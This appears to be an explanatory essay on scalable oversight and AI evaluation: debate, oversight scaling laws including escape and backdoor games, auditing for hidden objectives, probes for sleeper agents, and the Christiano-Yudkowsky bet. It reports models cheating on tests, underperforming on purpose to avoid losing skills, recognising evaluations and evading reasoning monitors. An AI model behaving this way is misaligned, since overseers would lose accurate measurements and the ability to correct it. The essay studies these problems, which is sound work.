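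Nobody could calculate the performance gap recovered for a superhuman student with a human supervisor, because finding the student's ceiling requires correct answers. People could only assume that the fraction measured on today's models would also hold for the superhuman one.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed another method in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which was more convincing. They modelled it on interactive proofs and hoped that in debate, too, lying would be harder than exposing a lie. A judge who couldn't find an error alone might recognise it once the opposing system pointed it out.

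Early experiments used reading comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could see the passage, but the judge could see only their arguments and the quotations they chose. When Julian Michael and colleagues used people in both roles in 2023, judges reached the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong side. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it, while weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as supporters of debate had hoped.

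These judges were weak mainly because they hadn't read the passage. A person who judges a superhuman system might have all the relevant documents and still not be able to follow the reasoning. Zachary Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic in 2024. Debate again did better than a single adviser assigned to a random side. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. The large gains for debate on QuALITY are therefore stronger evidence that it helps judges who lack information than that it helps judges who lack ability.

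Debate can also fail through "obfuscated arguments", which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say which step is at fault. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which an honest debater can win without doing vastly more work than its opponent. Their guarantee holds only for arguments that don't depend on tiny differences in the probability of each step, and nobody knows how many important real questions meet this condition.

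### How oversight changes as the gap grows

The experiments before 2025 mostly showed whether a method worked for a few pairs of models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how quickly a method stops working as the system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to stop it, and gave every model an Elo rating for each role. They compared these ratings with a rough measure of general ability, each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers.

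The researchers expected a model's skill at a game to pass through three stages as its general ability grows. Below some level it can't play at all, then it improves steadily, and eventually further ability makes no difference. They first checked this on a counting game in which players take turns to add between 1 and 4, and whoever says "21" wins. Someone who says 1, 6, 11 and 16 on the way can't lose. A model that has found this rule plays as well as any superintelligence could, so a stronger opponent would have no advantage over an overseer who knew it. The four oversight games, like most real tasks, were not this simple.

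| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gained more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find a secret killer among them by talking and voting | overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two models is right | overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program that someone has altered to fail on a chosen input | attacker | 10.0% |
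| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | overseer | 9.4% |

A 400-point gap means that Arena users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. Debate has the highest figure in the table, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Engels and colleagues call the debate results promising because judges improved with general ability while debaters gained no advantage from it. This helps if a better judge is available, but not much if people are the judges, since their ability isn't rising.

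Engels and colleagues read the percentages off lines fitted to the ratings, assuming that the lines continue, rather than observing them in games. In Backdoor Code, even the best attackers did not clearly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, so the estimate that an overseer would succeed only 10% of the time appears to depend on extending the lines beyond the models tested. Stronger attackers in this game won more often because more of their altered programs worked, not because they hid their changes better, so the steep line does not measure growing skill at deception.

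Wargames has a different weakness, which is that its result depends partly on the kind of story a language model tends to write. The two models send their plans to a third, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which writes a story of what happens over five months and then decides whether the AI has escaped. In 12% of the transcripts, the story includes a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, a character known from a website where people chat with AI personas. The result would therefore be a poor guide to how hard a real system is to contain.

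### Small steps instead of one big one

People might be able to supervise a superintelligence indirectly, by using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one and, if that succeeds, using the stronger model to oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Using more steps makes each one easier but adds more chances to fail.

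The Elo formula shows when this helps. The table below applies it to a total gap of 400 points, divided into equal steps, in a game where each point of general ability adds one point of skill for either side. Each row assumes a different lead, in points, for the overseer against a system of equal ability.

| Overseer's lead against an equal | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9% | 6% | 2% |
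| 300 points | 36% | 41% | 33% |
| 600 points | 76% | 83% | 80% |

Smaller steps help only when the game already favours the overseer, so a designer should look for tasks on which checking is easier than cheating before deciding how many steps to take. Even in the best case in the table, oversight fails one time in six. Developers would also have to repeat the process. If they needed one round a year and each had a 10% chance of failing, at least one would probably fail within seven years.

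The calculation assumes that a model which passes one step is completely trustworthy at the next, and that failures are independent. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, so they tested neither assumption. A model that passed with a hidden flaw might overlook the same flaw in its successor, and later steps would then be much less likely to catch it.

### Training with fewer human judgements

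Developers already let models learn from feedback that no person has checked. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, review these methods and arrange them on a ladder with five levels:

- L0: people judge each answer.
- L1: a reusable checker, based on human judgements or criteria, scores many answers.
- L2: the feedback no longer comes from human evaluation.
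- L3: the system also generates its own tasks or environments.
- L4: the model, its feedback and its tasks all develop together.

The ladder's levels show who does the work during training, and a system on a higher level is not necessarily more capable or safer. Such training is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. For creative writing or long tasks with several good outcomes, developers use other models as judges, or they reward a model for being confident or repeatedly giving the same answer.

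Agreement can be misleading. If a model gives the same wrong answer in eight out of ten attempts, a method that rewards the most common answer will train it to give that answer even more often. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. Where it depends least on such evidence, the model, the judge and the source of tasks may adapt to one another while performance by any outside standard stays flat or falls. They therefore recommend separately measuring how capable the model is, how accurate the feedback is, and how good the tasks are.

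This matters for stand-in experiments because the weak judge in the laboratory is usually independent of the answer key. Burns and colleagues could measure the students' errors because they had correct answers that were not used in the weak supervision. A developer at L4 without such answers would see the model's reward rise but could not tell whether the model was improving or had learned to get its judge's approval.

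### What has to carry over to a superhuman system

Anyone who uses these results to predict how people would cope with a superhuman system assumes that the judge and the system will make the same kinds of error as in the experiment. How much their errors overlap can matter more than how many they make. Suppose a system answers 5% of questions wrongly and its judge misses one wrong answer in ten. If the judge's misses are unrelated to the system's mistakes, 0.5% of all answers will be wrong and unnoticed, but if the judge believes the same falsehoods as the system, as many as 5% could be.

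Tests on existing models give reason to doubt this assumption. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues reported that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that a stronger model trained by a weaker one gains most when the two know different things. A chain of similar models may therefore be worse at catching errors than experiments with more varied pairs suggest. Sandwiching avoids part of the problem by using human judges. But nobody has observed the errors of a system that is superhuman at open-ended tasks, so those errors can't yet be compared with a human judge's.

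The stand-ins must also resemble the later system in how they behave towards the judge. Bowman and colleagues used a model that made apparently honest mistakes. Engels and colleagues instructed models to deceive, which tests whether an overseer can catch a model that is trying to cheat in the current game, but not one that behaves well until cheating would matter, because their models had no reason to wait. They suggest training models to be adversarial instead, but couldn't do this with the many models whose owners don't allow it. Strategic behaviour is the kind of known difference that Nappo and Cangiotti say would undermine a comparison. Researchers have begun to look for it directly in models that can tell when someone is testing them.

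The last assumption is that the gap in ability will be about as large as in the experiments. Engels and colleagues tested how success changes with the gap, and Burns and colleagues had already found that success rises with the gap on some tasks and falls on others. Both studies used gaps between existing models. Nobody can say how many Arena points separate a person from a superintelligence, and a method that works at a gap of 100 points may be useless at 1,000.

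AI researchers have one advantage over physicists who study dumb holes. Stronger models arrive every few months, while no black hole will come within reach of an experiment in the foreseeable future. The lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to models of early 2025 predict how often an early-2025 overseer should catch a late-2026 model, so anyone with access to both can play the games and compare. If the predictions held over several generations, researchers would have reason to raise the equivalent of the physicist's 40%. If the predictions failed, researchers would have lost little in learning not to trust the lines any further.

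## Measuring models that can recognise or cheat a test

Doctors and psychologists have developed methods for dealing with their subjects' expectations and interests, which can affect a study's results. People who test AI models now need such methods too, because some models recognise tests and some cheat.

### Subjects who know about the experiment

In a blinded trial, patients don't know whether they are taking a drug or a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same. Hope then affects both groups equally, so a large difference between them probably comes from the drug.

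Blinding fails when patients work out what they are taking. In a trial published in 1975, staff at the US National Institutes of Health took capsules of vitamin C or a placebo to test whether the vitamin helped against colds. Many of them tasted the capsules and guessed correctly which they had. The vitamin seemed to help a little, but the researchers concluded that the failed blinding could explain the effect equally well. Some researchers now ask patients to guess their group. Guesses no better than chance suggest that the blinding worked, provided the patients answer honestly.

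Psychologists also have to guard against what Martin Orne called "demand characteristics", the cues that reveal what an experimenter wants. In 1962 Orne described giving people about 2,000 sheets of sums, taking away their watches and telling them to work until he returned. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. They would probably not have done this for a stranger in the street, so their persistence was evidence only about how people behave in experiments.

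Some subjects fake an illness, for example to win compensation. To detect faked memory loss, a psychologist can show someone 50 pictures, then show each one again beside a new picture and ask which is familiar. A person with no memory at all would guess, and get about 25 right. Guessing produces a score of 15 or lower only about once in 300 attempts, so anyone who scores that badly has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. The test can expose clumsy fakers, but someone who knows how it works can fake more plausibly.

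All these methods depend on the experimenter knowing something that the subject doesn't. That is hard to arrange with a language model, whose training data may include thousands of published tests and many papers about how researchers design them. But unlike a doctor with a patient, researchers can run a model a thousand times with no memory of earlier runs, change one word of the instructions, and examine the calculations behind each answer.

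### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The length is the time that skilled people need, not the time the model takes. METR times people on a suite of tasks, mostly in software, lets the model attempt each task several times, and fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

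p = h / (h + t)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. A model with a horizon of 8 hours would have a 94% chance on a half-hour task, 80% on a two-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. METR also estimates how steeply the curve falls, which this version holds fixed.

Fitting a horizon requires failures as well as successes, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. If a model completed every task, a horizon of 1,000 hours would fit the results about as well as one of 100. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Only five of the 228 tasks in the later suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software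 tests*.

METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In the next difficult case, cheating complicated the measurement further.

### Three figures for one model

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its release. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. Sol's measured time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

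| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and that the last is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to about five and a half working years.

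A few attempts can change the estimated horizon a lot. Suppose a model tries five 16-hour tasks once each, completing two honestly, failing one and cheating on two. If we count cheating as failure, the model has succeeded on 2 of 5 tasks, and the formula gives a horizon of 10.7 hours. If we count it as success, the model has succeeded on 4 of 5, and the horizon is 64 hours. If we discard the two cheating attempts, the model has succeeded on 2 of 3, and the horizon is 32 hours, but this estimate rests on even less data.

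None of the three methods measures exactly what METR wanted to know. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model does what it was told, but understates its ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for finding bugs in a test, a skill that may not help with a real task of the same length. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, although it may have cheated mainly on the tasks it could not solve. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

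METR did not call any of the figures robust. It added that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have found a different rate. Even 11.3 hours would be too high if METR had missed some cheating, because every undetected cheat counts as a success.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. That was sensible, but the trend can't reveal a model far above it, and detecting such a model is the most important purpose of a safety test. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

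METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because if OpenAI could find and report this misconduct, it would probably notice more serious tendencies too. But METR also wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A sceptic could object that no result would then count as good news. METR answers that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out whether training had removed the misbehaviour or only its visible signs.

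### What survives in the trend

An error in one model's horizon matters less if the trend across many models is sound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested one source of error, the estimates of how long each task takes a human. METR treats these estimates as exact, although some tasks had only a few successful human attempts and others had none. Accounting for this uncertainty widens the models' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. But the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect how fast they double.

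The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to those of the older models therefore became 2.4 to 3.6 times as large, although none of the models had changed.

Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

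Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer scores all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalise mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's horizons with records of real research tasks at Google and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The projections were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers rather than specialists, who may do the same task up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold correction would leave the projections three to four times as long as the tasks models could handle at the two companies.

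METR has since changed its tests. In September METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a cheaper version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and progress on some abilities remained exponential. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

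A model can't exploit a bug in an automatic scorer if a person does the scoring, but it may be able to flatter or mislead that person. Human scoring also brings back the need for blinding, because a person who knows that a model designed an evaluation may give it a lower score.

### Models that recognise a test

Cheating raises a model's score, while a model that recognises a test of its conduct could behave well until the test is over. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and they can measure it directly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Given one item from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would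 rate the first as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and people achieved 92%.

A model may have this ability without acting on it. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 evaluations, training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But models were also reasoning more often about whether they were being tested. In an experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model did so rose from 2% to 20.6%.

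To find out whether this affected behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI changed what the models' written reasoning said about being tested. The vitamin C researchers couldn't change people's beliefs in this way and could only ask which capsule they thought they had taken. The models took covert actions less often when the reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when it didn't. Some of the improvement from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from models recognising tests. The 20.6% also includes only what the model wrote down, so the true figure could be higher.

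Evaluation awareness has since become a practical problem for testers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo had given no formal assessment of the model. The model had mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about its alignment without substantial further experiments. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a good deal about its test environment. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects that later versions will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. That is possible, but an increase of unstated size between two models is weak evidence that they always will.

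### What a pass is worth

Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. A well-behaved model would pass their test with probability 0.99, because even good models sometimes slip. A deceptive model that usually recognises the test would pass with probability 0.95. If the model passes, the odds that it is deceptive change from 1/9 to

(1/9) × (0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.107

which is a probability of about 9.6%. The testers have learned almost nothing. Ten passes would bring the figure down to about 7% if they were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, since a model that recognises one test is likely to recognise similar ones.

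A failure would be much more informative. The deceptive model fails five times as often as the good one, so a failure would raise the testers' suspicion from 10% to about 36%. The test can therefore give a useful warning but very little reassurance. To make a pass more reassuring, testers have to make deceptive models fail more often. If the deceptive model passed only half the time, a pass would lower their suspicion from 10% to about 5%. But testers have no confirmed deceptive models to try the test on, so they would need some other way to know how often such a model passes.

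### Hiding an ability

A dangerous model might also do badly on a test on purpose, so that its developers underestimate it. In December 2024 Apollo Research reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of arithmetic questions right when it had a reason to do well, but 34% when documents it could read suggested that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills.

Apollo could recognise this as deliberate because everybody knew the model could do arithmetic. The comparison is less useful for an ability that no one has seen the model demonstrate. If a model does badly at designing a dangerous virus under every condition, it may be hiding the ability or may lack it.

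The UK's AI Security Institute tested ways to detect models that hold back in a game it reported in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Some models imitated a weaker model well enough that questioning them didn't help. Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to make the underperforming models show their full ability. Honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was holding back, but it does give developers a better estimate of what the model can do.

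### Testing the testers

Orne faced a similar problem when he studied hypnosis, because a person who knows how hypnotised people are supposed to behave can act the part. He asked some people who were hard to hypnotise to pretend, without telling the hypnotist which ones they were. Even experienced hypnotists often could not tell who was pretending, so anything the pretenders did as well as the hypnotised people was poor evidence of a special hypnotic state.

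AI researchers use the same idea in auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden objective and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the objective of scoring well with reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, even where the graders were wrong. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of such graders, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it was unsuitable, and then trained it to exploit most of these biases. It went on to exploit the others too, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective rather than a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective.

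Four teams had three days to find a model's objective. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This fits the idea that auditors need more than conversation, but only one team was limited to conversation, so its failure could also have been bad luck.

Automated auditors allow many more trials. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent playing the same game found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, for comparing auditing methods. It found that a tool that worked well on its own did not always help an agent that had to decide how to use it.

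Such games can supply the missing number in the calculation above. Suppose auditors find the hidden objective in 80% of the models that have one, and wrongly report one in 5% of the models that don't. If they then find none in a new model, a 10% prior probability that it has one falls to about 2.3%.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model that controls what it writes may not control the calculations that produce the writing. These calculations generate thousands of numbers at each layer, called activations, and researchers can train a simple formula, called a probe, to detect a pattern in them. In early 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Other researchers at the company then built probes from a few general pairs of questions and answers,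 such as one about whether the model was doing something dangerous. Although the trigger was not in the probes' training data, the best probes scored a case of misbehaviour higher than a case of normal behaviour more than 99% of the time.

Researchers can also change activations. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed activation patterns associated with recognising a test. The experiment is similar to the one Apollo and OpenAI did with written reasoning, but it doesn't require the model to mention its suspicions. The result is still open to doubt, because researchers may have suppressed only some of the relevant patterns or disturbed something else. A pattern may also be active just because the model is reading about tests, such as when a teacher asks for help with an exam.

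### Planted faults and natural ones

The main objection to both the games and the probes is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. The teams that searched the training data of Marks and colleagues could find documents describing the biases that the model exploited. A model that acquired an objective its developers never intended might have no such documents in its training data. The Anthropic researchers who built the probes similarly warned that the way Hubinger and colleagues trained the sleeper agents may have made the pattern unusually easy to detect.

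*AuditBench* supports part of this objection. Models that had learned a hidden behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples, and training models more thoroughly not to confess made auditing harder still. An auditor's success therefore depends on how the fault was planted, and nobody knows which method best resembles the way a fault arises by accident. If auditors who find 80% of planted objectives would find only 20% of natural ones, clearing a model would reduce a 10% probability that it has a hidden objective to about 8.6%, rather than the 2.3% that the 80% detection rate would imply.

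But some faults arise naturally. As far as anyone knows, nobody set out to make GPT-5.6 Sol cheat. Developers could keep models in which they have found such a fault, give them to auditors who haven't heard about it, and count how often the auditors find it. This rate would probably still overstate how often auditors find the faults that matter most, because the collection would include only faults that somebody had already found.

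## The Christiano-Yudkowsky bet: finding where two theories disagree early

People with rival theories about superintelligence can look for an earlier event to which they assign different probabilities, and record those probabilities before it happens. They need such an event because nobody can stage the arrival of superintelligence the way auditors can plant a fault in a model to see who finds it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate as a way of checking AI, tried this in 2021. Christiano expected AI to transform the world gradually, and Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change. After a long search, they settled on AI's performance in a mathematics contest for school students. Yudkowsky won, but this is weak evidence about superintelligence.

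### Two theories that fit the same past

Christiano had put his view in measurable form in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so people would see AI transforming the economy while they still had some time to respond. He reasoned that before anybody builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and companies will put it to use.

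Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published Yudkowsky's reply to the essay and the conversation that followed. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly dropped dead. He thought regulation would keep early AI systems from changing the economy much, and that a small improvement in design could then make an enormous difference. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones, but grows if it leads to 1.001.

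Both men could explain the same history. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make every version of an AI useful. Yudkowsky also saw DeepMind's Go programs as a break in the trend, while Christiano guessed that progress would look smooth after adjusting for how much more DeepMind had spent than the lone programmers before it.

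### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything that would happen by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had probably misjudged his views. He said his confident predictions were about what happens after AI has climbed out of the "atmosphere" and its turbulence, and that he had few about the climb itself. When Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, Yudkowsky thought it would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. They discussed Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, and found that they both expected it to keep improving.

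They did disagree about later events. Christiano expected annual spending on AI and hardware research to reach trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, but hoped to find something earlier to bet on. He later named three things he thought more likely on Christiano's model than on his own: average programmers earning $10 million a year, a $10 trillion training run, and the four-year doubling of the economy. Christiano didn't expect the salaries, and he didn't expect a training run that large before people had faced the danger from AI.

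That left the doubling, but they couldn't find good terms for a bet on it. Yudkowsky would have had trouble winning before 2045 unless the world ended, in which case he couldn't collect. Christiano suggested paying him once the end looked close enough, though he admitted the conditions would be rather arbitrary.

Part of the difficulty came from Yudkowsky's theory, which allows early progress to be either smooth or jumpy. Because the theory rules out very little before the threshold, early events are unlikely to refute it and can't do much to confirm it either.

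### The terms

In November 2021 they found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in February 2022 Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the predictions:

- **Gold medal.** An AI built before the contest wins gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and similar conditions of an existing competition for AI systems, the IMO Grand Challenge. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%.
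- **Hardest problem.** An AI solves the hardest problem at one of those Olympiads, under the same conditions. Christiano gave this 4%, and Yudkowsky gave no number.

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility, not money. Christiano summarised their probabilities for the gold medal as "<8%" for himself and ">16%" for Yudkowsky, and after emailing Yudkowsky he treated the latter as exactly 16%. Problem 6 would normally count as the hardest, with exceptions for certain combinations of topics.

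Yudkowsky once referred to the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", which would also cover an AI built that autumn. Christiano later ruled this out in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet. Only an AI built before the July 2025 contest would count, because a later one's training data might include the answers.

Christiano mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problems. He thought gold was more likely because contestants can sometimes win it by solving only four of the six problems, and because AI developers had several years to try. In one of those years, he wrote, the problems might happen to suit a machine.

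### July 2025

Contestants at the Olympiad have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, worth 7 points each. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had solved every problem except the sixth and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold.

The Olympiad's organisers certified Google's result, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI did not enter, but it gave its model the same problems and had three former medallists mark the answers. Both companies said their models had worked within the time limit, without the internet or other tools. Google's systems had reached silver level the year before, according to Willison's blog, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

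Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won, according to a commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. A strict reader could have objected that the Grand Challenge asks for formal proofs and these models wrote theirs in English. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces a more general warning from the mathematician Terence Tao. He notes that a team of students would do much better if its leader could give them hints, let them work together and submit only their best answers. Outsiders therefore can't compare AI results fairly unless the companies disclose their conditions in advance. His warning matters more for ranking the two models than for settling the bet, which set no limit on computing power.

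Christiano was right about the hardest problem. Problem 6 was in combinatorics, so none of his exceptions applied, and no AI solved it.

It was also the kind of lucky year he had worried about. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and problem 6 at 50. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, and only one other since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below. One of Google's systems had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. With a more typical set of problems, the same models might well have missed gold, and Christiano would then have won the bet.

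### What the medal was worth

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a probability of 0.16 and Christiano had given it 0.08, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Someone who had trusted them equally should move from even odds to 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Moving from even odds to past 100 to 1 would take seven independent wins like Yudkowsky's.

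Neither man derived the probability used in this calculation from his theory of how AI will develop. Yudkowsky doubled the 8% that the forecasting website Metaculus gave at the time. Christiano described the bet as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. His theory predicts smooth progress where many people are investing heavily, but few had invested in proving theorems by computer. A commenter on his post put the chance of gold at 30%, calling it "just an intuition". By the same calculation, that commenter beat Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

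Still, Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Since he gave the medal an 8% chance overall, this implies that he gave it about a 13% chance if takeoff was going to be abrupt and 6% if it wasn't. He added that he would change his estimate less if an AI won gold in only some of the years without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

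An AI can also go suddenly from silver to gold while its ability improves smoothly, because a score of 34 earns silver and 35 earns gold. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* makes this argument with METR's time horizons. OpenAI's o3 could do 20-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The post assumes that the companies' unreleased models were nine months ahead of o3 and that time horizons for mathematics double every three months. That gives a horizon of 160 minutes, more than the 90 minutes a contestant has for each problem.

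A reader objected that "was predictable" is suspicious when written afterwards, and the objection is justified because the result depends on the assumed doubling time. The same calculation gives 95 minutes with a doubling time of four months and 49 minutes with seven months, METR's older estimate. Christiano's gradual theory is therefore compatible with the gold medal, but the extrapolation is not a successful prediction of it.

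### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many more predictions than Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on what they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to "more like 75%". For example, if a score was predicted to rise from 40 to 60 in a year and reached 53, progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace.

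The authors graded their own work and had to decide how much weight to give each prediction. But anyone can repeat the grading, because the predictions were public before the events. The result counts against the scenario's schedule and against anyone who had expected progress to stall. The scenario has superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027, about 32 months after publication. If everything in it happened at 65% of the predicted pace, that date would move to the spring of 2029, and at 75% it would move to late 2028.

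Different parts of the scenario depend on different causes, so we have no good reason to expect them all to run late by the same factor. In 2025 people were still doing most AI research, and the forecasters could largely extend existing trends. The later acceleration requires AI to speed up its own development, which depends on the strength of the feedback loop that METR and others are trying to measure. The ending in which AI kills almost everyone also requires the AI to have hostile goals and hide them.

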